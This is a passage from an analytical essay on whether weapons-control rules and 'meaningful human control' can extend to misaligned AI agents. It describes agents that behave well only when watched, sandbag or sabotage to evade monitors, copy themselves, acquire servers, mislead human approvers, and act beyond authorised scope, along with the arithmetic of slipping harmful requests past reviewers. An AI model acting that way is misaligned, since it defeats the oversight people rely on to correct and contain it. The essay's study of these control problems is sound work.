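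If the navy's state has joined the 1977 treaty, it had to review the boat before putting it into service. The review should have included the model, since it picks the targets. The commander had to judge whether the boat's attacks would be lawful, and relied on the square because it contained no civilian traffic. Once the model changed the boundary, that judgement no longer matched what the boat was doing. Under the draft clause on self-modification, the navy should have made the change impossible, perhaps by storing the boundary in a separate device that could cut the engine and lock the gun.

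The December draft would have the state investigate the attack. Officers could be in serious trouble if they had ignored test results showing that the model crossed boundaries. The company that trained the model would have no direct duty under these rules, but the navy could have imposed one by contract. UNODA's summary of a side event at the talks describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, and carry out legal reviews and checks. The navy could have required the company to show that the model stayed within limits it was able to break.

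Most of these duties would not apply if the boat had left the square and returned without firing, because there would have been no attack to judge and no civilian harm. The draft asked for investigations of incidents that might involve violations of IHL, and leaving the square might not count as one. The clause on self-modification would still apply, so it matters that its place in the adopted report is uncertain.

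The cloud firm would have no duties under the weapons rules in any version of the story. Its servers are not weapons, and nobody has to review the model under Article 36 or keep it within a defined area. Depending on the country, the firm might have duties under its contracts, data-protection law or rules on AI. If the model had broken into another company's account, laws on computer intrusion might apply, although prosecutors would struggle to find a person who intended the crime. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator and warned that powerful systems can spread widely before anyone identifies the risks. If Parliament acted on the report, the cloud firm might acquire duties similar to the navy's under AI law rather than the weapons rules.

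A connection between the two customers could complicate matters. If the firm's servers ran a program that helped the boat recognise ships, then on Sari's broad reading that program might be a component of the weapon. The copy of the model that manages the servers would be harder to classify. It keeps the program running but does not itself help to find a target, so it seems closer to the weather station or the electricity supply.

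Suppose the navy's investigators trace the attack on the ferry to the way the company rewarded the model in training. The cloud firm's copy has the same fault, but the GGE text does not require the navy to warn the firm. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and allowing for national security and commercial secrecy. The company might choose to tell its other customers. If it did not, the navy could take its copy out of service because of a known fault while the cloud firm's copy went on renting servers.

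### Coverage and extension

The objection is correct about coverage. The weapons rules apply to the early steps of the path only when the system is a weapon or part of one, and the research company's agent is neither. A binding treaty would not change this if it kept the same scope. It would give states firmer duties about their boats and drones but leave the cloud firm's position unchanged. Sari's broad reading would cover the military uses of some civilian models, but not their other uses.

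Extending the rules is more promising, though some clauses extend more easily than others. The bar on self-modification is the easiest to extend, because permissions limit a civilian agent as mission parameters limit a weapon. The reason for the clause on effects also applies outside war: people who start a powerful system should be able to foresee and limit what it will do. But that clause is restricted to attacks, and unless that restriction were removed, it would not cover the hidden copies and the rented servers.

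Legal review is harder to extend. Reviewers can check a weapon against a large body of law on what armed forces may do to people and objects. No comparable law sets out how much computing power a research agent may acquire or when it may copy itself, so someone would have to write the standard before a reviewer could apply it. The reviewer would also need to look beyond intended use, since misalignment concerns behavior the developer did not intend.

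The case for extending the weapons rules to misaligned AI is weakest when it appeals to government support. Predictability, traceability and limits on manufacture are among the ideas that would help most with misaligned AI, but states removed them from the report before adopting it. Nobody can therefore cite the adopted report as evidence that governments accept those limits even for weapons. An advocate can still argue that the reasons for them were good, and AI negotiators could adapt wording from the drafts.

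## Whether human control means the same thing when the system has its own aims

Anyone who extends the weapons rules to misaligned AI has to rely on the principle behind them, that people should stay in control. Diplomats in Geneva argued for years over how to word that principle but did not produce a theory of it. If control means something different when a system has its own aims, the principle may be harder to extend to AI than the shared phrase "human control" makes it seem.

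*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) attributes the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. They proposed two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

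### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

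Tracking requires the system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is what the system would have done if the circumstances had been different. Suppose a commander wants to hit a building only if there are no children inside. Hitting an empty building doesn't show that a weapon tracks this reason, because it might have fired even with children inside. It must also hold fire when children are there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

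Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for what it does. The same person must meet both conditions, so if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the requirement is not met. The decision for which someone is responsible may come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering properly at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

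Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and neither guarantees that the attack is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against a town may have meaningful control of it and be culpable for that reason.

### The conditions outside war

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted their account to apply to self-driving cars. A car would have to respond to traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road. It would not need to handle every situation, because planners can change the road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it drives in a separate lane where it never meets them.

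Liu and Xu apply the idea to driving, medicine and the courts. They would let AI decide routine matters such as data entry, while people make the final decision in surgery. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to research, where scientists' understanding of how a program behaves has to meet the standards of their own discipline.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contains the application closest to the research company's agent. It describes a hypothetical agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded to the immediate reasons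 but missed a more distant one, the professor's commitment to teaching, and no single refusal would have revealed this.

Baum and colleagues propose that the professor set out beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she would read its records and revise these instructions. This resembles a commander limiting a munition's area and search time before launch, since in both cases people exercise most of their control before the machine acts. But written instructions achieve nothing unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to them, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, and in a misaligned agent that mechanism has failed.

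### A system that behaves well when watched

A misaligned system fails the tracking condition by definition, so the concept names the fault correctly. It is much less help in finding it.

The photographs show why. A tester can discover that the program was looking at snow by showing it a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. If an agent behaves well only when it believes it is being observed, testers cannot remove the observation in the same way, because every test involves it. The best they can do is create a test that the agent cannot distinguish from an unobserved situation.

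Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models. Because the models were asked to classify the records, these scores do not show that models think about the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

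Some evidence suggests that they do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train two models not to take covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But awareness of being tested itself made covert actions rarer, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

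The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. This may not contradict the other evidence, since the effect may differ between models and between kinds of behaviour. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

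Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. Mythos 5 reasoned roughly this way in Anthropic's tests, although it was using the real internet.

Another source of evidence for developers is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but it has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. According to the news site Forkast, a measure of that control rose from 16.1 per cent to 60.9 per cent. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately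 underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, and there is no evidence that Astra hides its conduct in ordinary use. But a model could also draw fewer flags because it had become harder to catch. OpenAI added in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

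The word "verifiably" implies that if nobody can distinguish a well-aligned model from one that behaves well only when watched, neither is under meaningful human control, even though the well-aligned one would never do any harm. I think this is the right result for a system that could do great damage, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it doesn't tell the developer how to meet that burden. The draft clause on predictability assumed that realistic trials show how a weapon will behave in battle. Weapons are easier to test this way because a missile does not fly differently when engineers are watching.

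### Tracing a fault that nobody knew about

The tracing condition seems easier to satisfy, because engineers chose what to reward in the research company's agent and a manager granted its permissions. But at least one of them must also have understood, or been in a position to understand, what the agent might do. If a reasonable investigation would have exposed its aim, they were in that position and should be held responsible for not investigating. If no available method would have exposed it, the condition is not met for the aim itself. One could still reason as with the drunk driver, and hold them responsible for deploying an agent they knew they could not check.

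Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that whoever deploys an agent must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they did nothing wrong, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Answering for harm here means giving an explanation, which may turn out to be a good excuse. The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer if its safeguards failed. Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy high-risk agents if developers cannot yet build ones that people can properly inspect and correct.

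These arguments deal well with the worry that nobody is responsible, but they do less to address the harm itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to find someone to blame. But a person who does not know about a system's hidden aim may fail to prevent the harm, however motivated they are. With most weapons, an inquiry after one bad strike can at least improve the next decision, whereas an inquiry after a permanent loss of control would come too late to restore it.

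### What approval by a person assumes

Making the agent ask a person before it does anything risky works only if that person has time to think and accurate information, and if the system does not shape what the person sees. Like Aguirre's critics, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned that people "in the loop" may control nothing because they lack information or options.

The professor would first run out of time to review her agent's messages, because it handles dozens an hour. At sixty an hour, she would have one minute for each and no time for other work, so she might as well write the replies herself. She could review only the important ones, but someone or something would have to decide which those are. If the agent decides, it controls what reaches her.

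False information can mislead even a careful approver, as it did the manager who raised the research agent's budget. An agent can also mislead without stating anything false, because it writes the request, chooses when to send it and can leave things out. Barrett and colleagues consider an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag signs of a planned bombing. The officers act on what the agent flags. If it doesn't flag a conversation, they have nothing to reject or approve, and may believe there is no threat.

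People can defer too much even to an honest system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how participants responded to the advice.

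Most participants were not soldiers, and none faced the consequences of shooting down the wrong aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained officer would defer. It does suggest that a short course on AI could leave approvers more credulous than no course. The advice also did not come from a system with an interest in persuading anyone, whereas a misaligned agent might learn which reviewers are likely to approve its requests.

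### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a misaligned agent submits 22 harmful requests among many ordinary ones, and the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each, independently of the rest. The chance of catching all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, which is just under 10 per cent:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

So there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A much better reviewer, who caught 99 per cent, would let at least one of the 22 through about 20 per cent of the time. With 230 harmful requests, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent.

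The calculation assumes that reviews are independent, and real ones are unlikely to be. Some departures from independence help the reviewer. If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches a harmful request, the agent's first attempt has to succeed, so the chance that anything passes is only 10 per cent, however many requests it had planned. This requires the staff to treat a caught request as a warning about the agent and not as a bug. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, approved new experiments only a day after they had erased the agents' messages in July 2026.

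A reviewer with a blind spot might always recognise nine out of ten kinds of harmful request and never recognise the tenth. If all 22 requests are of one kind, chosen at random, there is again only a 10 per cent chance that any get through, but if one does, all 22 do.

A reviewer's success rate can fall, because reviewers tire and an agent can reword the requests they refuse. If rewording lowered the rate to 70 per cent, at least one of the 22 would almost certainly pass. The agent might also split a harmful plan into steps that are each harmless, as the refusals to students were. A 90 per cent success rate at catching harmful requests would then be irrelevant, because no single request would be harmful.

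How much one success matters depends on what the agent gains from it. An extra hour of computing time may not matter at all, but an administrator's password might let it act without further approvals.

### Deception by an enemy

The weapons rules take deception into account. The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, so commanders have to expect that what their sensors show may be false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list of things a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon or take it over.

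This experience is useful because armed forces already know to confirm a report from a second source and plan for the loss of a radio link. The intelligence agency in Barrett and colleagues' example takes similar precautions. Its officers read samples of the messages that the agent did not flag, and compare its flags with what they learn about bomb threats from other sources. Neither check requires them to trust the agent. Sampling would catch an agent that often left threats unflagged, but it could easily miss one that did so once.

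An inflatable tank can fool a sensor, but the sensor has no aims of its own, and the commander can send a scout to check. With a misaligned agent, the deception may come from the system that collects the information and writes the report. Most of its reports may also be accurate and valuable, so a commander who distrusted them all would lose useful information.

Tampering is a closer comparison, because a weapon that an enemy has secretly altered also serves aims its users did not intend. An army can try to prevent tampering by keeping intruders away from its software, but a misaligned aim can come from the developer's own training, so there may be no intruder to keep out and no clean copy to restore.

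The law's tolerance of honest, reasonable mistakes is also a problem. It is fair to a commander whom the enemy has tricked, but applied to an AI company it would excuse the staff whenever the system deceived them well enough, so their excuse would be strongest in the most dangerous cases.

### Control as getting what one wants

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and does not mention responsibility in the definition. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and successes that depend on luck. They say control requires that people can keep setting and changing their goals, and that they have a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. People also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of the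 parts must fit the goals of the whole.

This is better than tracking and tracing for locating a failure. In the research company, the agent's aim does not fit the company's, its false results corrupt the sensing, and the staff cannot intervene on its hidden copies. The company also depends on the agent, which makes changing course hard. Chin and colleagues add that control can differ by level, so the company could remain in control of its payroll while losing control of its research.

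The definition does not require anyone to be responsible for the system, so a company could achieve all its goals through a system for which nobody would be accountable and still count as controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not call that meaningful control, nor would the states that want a responsible chain of command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is closer to the purpose of the rules on weapons.

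The difficulty with testing also applies to the word "reliably". If an agent behaves well only until it has enough copies of itself, the company can achieve its goals today and may not find out until later that it was never doing so reliably.

Chin and colleagues' definition has a practical advantage here because it depends on whether people can still get the things they care about, not on whether they control the AI system itself. A town that lets an AI system run its waterworks could keep pumps that staff can work by hand. If the system turned out to be misaligned, the town would still have water, even if no test had revealed the system's aims.

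## How keeping AI away from weapons limits the harm it can do

Keeping weapons out of an AI system's reach protects people by removing one means the system could use to achieve harmful aims. This works even if every test has missed those aims, though it does not correct them. In this respect the weapons rules bear directly on misalignment, although the diplomats who drafted them were mostly thinking about the conduct of war.

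### What a system without weapons has to do

Suppose the research company's agent has hidden copies of itself in a data centre, and the police arrive to cut off the electricity. If the agent controls armed drones, it can threaten or kill the officers. Without weapons, it must persuade, deceive or pay people to stop the officers, and those people may refuse or warn someone. When AISI's agent pressed a person to approve its malicious code, that person refused.

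A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and governments have fallen when their soldiers refused. Autonomous weapons could free a dictator, or a misaligned AI system, from depending on people to use force.

A plot that needs many helpers is fragile because all of them have to keep quiet. If a plan requires twenty people and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With a hundred people it is about 0.6 per cent. Recruiting more people therefore raises an agent's risk of exposure, whereas submitting more harmful requests to a reviewer raises its chance of getting one approved. The agent can reduce the risk of being reported by hiding the purpose of each task, since a courier who delivers a parcel or a technician who installs a server may see nothing worth reporting.

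For now, agents need people for many physical tasks. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that agents cannot get past the screening of chemical purchases on their own, overcome strong physical security or place a device inside a secured building. They are discussing terrorists who use AI, but a misaligned agent would meet the same obstacles. They add that agents in laboratories can already design chemical syntheses and operate robotic equipment, and that agents may need people less as they gain access to robots and purchasing systems. This protection could therefore weaken even if no army ever gave an AI system a weapon.

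Every weapon that can fight without people increases the harm an AI agent could do by breaking in, even if nobody has put the agent in charge of the weapon. An agent that broke into the electronics of an ordinary tank would still need its crew, but might need only the right password to control an autonomous tank. No agent is known to have taken over a weapon this way, and military networks are probably harder to break into than Hugging Face was.

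The GGE elements help less against theft of weapons than against misuse by their owners. They mostly restrict how forces use lethal autonomous weapons, so a state could properly limit the area and duration of every mission while storing thousands of weapons that an intruder could launch without those limits. A state worried about theft by an AI system would do better to require a person to physically arm each weapon, or to build the limits into hardware that no network can reach.

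### AI in and around nuclear command

How much harm a system could do also depends on the weapons it controls. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider swarms of autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because cost and production limits make them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. The chapter predates the AI-coordinated drone attacks by Ukrainian forces in 2025, but those involved far fewer drones than a catastrophe on that scale would require.

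Maas and colleagues see much more potential for catastrophe in the use of AI with nuclear weapons. They describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against these weapons and their command systems could make nuclear escalation more likely. They are concerned with military AI of today and the near future, which can fail unexpectedly or be subject to enemy interference, so their argument does not depend on AI having aims of its own.

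A misaligned system could use some of the same routes without launching a missile itself. If it analysed early-warning data, it could falsely report an attack to a president who had only minutes to respond. The president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so Biden and Xi's promise to keep that decision human would not be broken. AI could also increase the danger from outside the command system. If one country used it to track another's missile submarines, the other country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and plan to fire sooner.

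A nuclear war would also destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres, which most misaligned systems would presumably want to keep. A system might gain more by threatening a war than by starting one. A deliberate nuclear attack by a misaligned AI is therefore less likely than it might seem, but a system could still cause a war by misjudging how a government will react to a false report.

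Human control over the launch decision is valuable because it prevents an AI system from firing the weapons directly. To deal with false reports, a government would also need sources of warning that do not pass through the same system, and people who can compare those sources in the time available.

### How war could weaken the safeguard

Governments are most tempted to relax limits on military AI when they are at war. Kempkey and colleagues examine civil wars, proxy wars, regional conflicts and other wars that are not between great powers. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They ask whether such wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI, and propose three hypotheses.

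One argument is that war makes armed forces more likely to deploy misaligned AI, meaning to connect it to important infrastructure such as military command, logistics and intelligence. Careful alignment work takes time and money, and a side that fears defeat may not want to wait. This assumes that alignment requires giving up some speed or capability, which may be wrong. Commanders at war may also be more cautious than usual, because a weapon that fails in battle can be disastrous for the side that relied on it.

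War may also lead people to give an AI system more dangerous permissions, which Kempkey and colleagues call affordances. A long war leaves a state short of officials and officers, and a fragile state may replace them with AI. A misaligned system would then have secret information, the power to issue commands and fewer people checking its work. But AI could also help the remaining officials coordinate and keep better records, and might reduce corruption. Kempkey and colleagues expect the outcome to depend largely on whether AI supports human oversight or replaces it.

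The third hypothesis is that war makes a misaligned system harder to notice and stop. Outsiders may lack reliable information from a war zone. If they learn of a strange attack, they may be unable to tell whether AI caused it. Even if they can, there may be no one with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. AI systems on different sides could also interact in ways no one intended. However, satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information may make wars easier to observe than they used to be.

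Kempkey and colleagues stress that the evidence for these hypotheses is thin. They call loss of control the most speculative part of their paper and treat it as a priority for further work. They decline to give even rough estimates, because numbers would suggest a precision they do not have. Every hypothesis also depends on smaller states or armed groups obtaining highly capable systems. The 2026 incidents they cite, at OpenAI and AISI, happened in tests, so they provide no evidence about the effect of war.

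The hypothesis about permissions seems the most plausible of the three, since an army short of staff officers has an obvious reason to give their work to AI. It also shows a weakness in relying on weapons rules, because many of the permissions would involve command, supplies and intelligence. The army might keep a rule against giving AI control of weapons and still have a misaligned system running most of its headquarters.

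### Power that does not depend on a weapon

Most military uses of AI were never likely to be in weapons. Maas and colleagues quote Michael Horowitz, who expected armies to use algorithms mainly for tasks such as logistics and training. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used a planning program called DART to schedule transport, and the Pentagon's research agency reportedly claimed that this one use had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. Armies therefore have good reason to automate supply, and none of the GGE's limits on targets, area or time would apply to a program like DART.

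An AI that controls supplies has military power even if it is kept away from weapons. For example, a misaligned logistics system could send fuel and ammunition to one division and invent delays for the rest. The commander could then fight only with that division, even though every soldier would still be obeying human orders.

Cyber operations are a bigger gap because they let a system coerce people without a weapon or a willing helper. An agent could shut down a hospital's computers and demand money or access in exchange for restoring them. If patients died, the effect would resemble that of a weapon, but the GGE elements would not apply, even in a war where IHL treated the operation as an attack. The claim that an unarmed system needs human helpers is therefore weakest where people depend on networked machines they cannot run by hand.

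A system that recommends targets or advises commanders needs people to act on its output. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that the main danger is how AI may change the thinking of human decision-makers in a conflict, not machines deciding to exterminate humanity. They worry that a program that classifies activity as hostile takes over part of human judgement and puts more moral distance between those who order an attack and those who suffer it.

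Their argument is about human use of AI, but it also shows what a misaligned adviser could do. It could describe a convoy as hostile, or offer a general three plans and leave out the one that would restrict the AI's own access. The general would still make the formal decision, but with the same limited information and time that make human approval unreliable elsewhere. However, other officers might have seen the convoy, and a pilot might refuse to bomb it. An AI adviser has more influence than a system with no access to commanders, but people have more chances to refuse its plans than if it could fire the weapons itself.

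### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has tried to keep its model, Claude, out of autonomous weapons by contract. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a government version of Claude in March 2025. The terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

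The company's main stated reason for its limits on weapons was reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on improving the systems' reliability. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgement of professional troops. In an email that the court quotes, he based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

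Ethics also played a part, particularly in the dispute over surveillance, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei appealed to conscience in refusing the Pentagon's demands (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). But he did not argue that a machine must never decide to kill, and a sufficiently reliable weapon with proper oversight would apparently meet his objection.

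His statement did not mention misalignment. The court came closer in its order, noting that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Unreliability in this sense includes misalignment. Still, Anthropic said it feared a grave mistake, not that Claude would use weapons for its own goals.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon did object to a supplier setting the limits. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop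 using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority did not think this statute required a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge did. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die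 as a result.

Both sides thus appealed to the model's unpredictability, Anthropic because it feared that Claude might do the wrong thing with a weapon and the Pentagon because it feared that Claude might do nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas, one of the majority judges, as saying at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". The dispute is a real example of Aguirre's dilemma about obedience. A supplier might respond to the ruling by training its models to refuse less, which would reassure military commanders but would not stop a misaligned model from pursuing its own aims.

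On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department had stopped using the company's products.

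On 20 November the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The California court described a much narrower disagreement over autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

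Even before the dispute, the contract was a weak safeguard. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the department used Claude, and Hegseth had other suppliers who raised no such concerns. The terms also did not prohibit cyber operations and planning work, through which a misaligned system could gain influence without a weapon. A binding law against fully autonomous weapons would at least have applied to every supplier. It would also have excluded those weapons from the department's demand for "all lawful uses".

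## What a rule on AI autonomy itself would have to say

Weapons rules oblige commanders to limit a weapon's targets, area and time, and to foresee the effects of an attack. A rule on AI autonomy could have a similar structure, but it would have to bind different people, apply earlier and respond to a different event. It might say:

*A company that trains or runs an AI agent must limit the resources the agent may gain, its copying of itself and any changes to its own goals. The company must enforce these limits in a way the agent cannot alter, and may not continue training or deploy the agent until it can show that the agent will keep to them.*

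| Part of the rule | Weapons | AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States, commanders and operators | The company that trains the agent, and any company that runs it |
| When the duty starts | Mostly when someone plans an attack | During training |
| What triggers it | A use of force | Gaining resources, copying itself or changing its own goals |
| What people must limit | Targets, area, duration and number of engagements | Money, computing power, access and number of copies |
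| What people must foresee | The effects of an attack | What the agent does when it has a chance to exceed its limits |
| What people must be able to stop | The weapon | Every copy of the agent, including copies it started itself |

The rule should give the commander's duties to the developer, who decides which behavior to reward and can test the agent before it has any real permissions. A duty that began at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, since most of the agents that attacked it were copies of a model OpenAI never meant to release. Companies that run someone else's agent should have duties too, because they decide what it may spend and which systems it may enter.

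The trigger about goals can only apply to changes that no person has approved, because developers change a model's goals whenever they retrain it. An agent could also change its goals indirectly, by helping to train its successor.

### The agent that rents more servers

Suppose an AI agent manages a concert ticket seller's website, which normally needs 40 servers. When a singer announces a tour, the agent rents 360 more to handle the rush. A misaligned agent might rent the same 360 servers from the same supplier to run copies of itself. An inspector who saw only the invoice could not tell what the servers were for.

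This is less of a problem for weapons rules because an attack is an act of violence, which always needs a justification. Renting a server doesn't need one, so the AI rule needs some other way to mark the point at which ordinary behaviour becomes a violation. The obvious candidates are limits on authority and quantity.

Under a limit on authority, the company might allow the agent to rent servers only for the website and only from one account. The agent would break the rule if it rented even one server through another department's account. But the limit restricts the agent only as much as the company's instructions do, and a careless company could authorise almost anything. Somebody also has to check what the servers are doing, because the agent may rent them only for the website.

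A limit on quantity is easier to check. If the company sets it at 500 servers, the supplier can refuse to rent the agent any more, whatever the agent says it needs them for. But on an ordinary day, a misaligned agent could rent 460 extra servers without breaking the limit. If the company lowers the limit to 100, the site will crash when the tickets go on sale.

Agents could also gain a great deal together while each stayed within its own limit. About 1,200 agents shared the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026. If each had been allowed ten servers, together they could have rented 12,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. The company would need a combined limit for all its agents, and even that would not cover agents cooperating across companies.

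The two kinds of limit work best together. The ticket company could let the agent rent up to 100 servers from its own account and require a manager to approve anything above that. The manager might then have to decide only on the few days a year when a big tour goes on sale, and would have time to look at the sales figures. This reduces the problems of human approval, though an agent that controlled the sales figures could still mislead the manager.

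Developers already test whether models respect limits on their authority. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. The model did worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The case shows that a company can find such a fault before release and act on it. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A rule would have to require a company to find and act on such faults even if it preferred to release the model.

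### The Beijing statement

Scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have already written a short version of the rule. They met in Beijing in March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Under another red line, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

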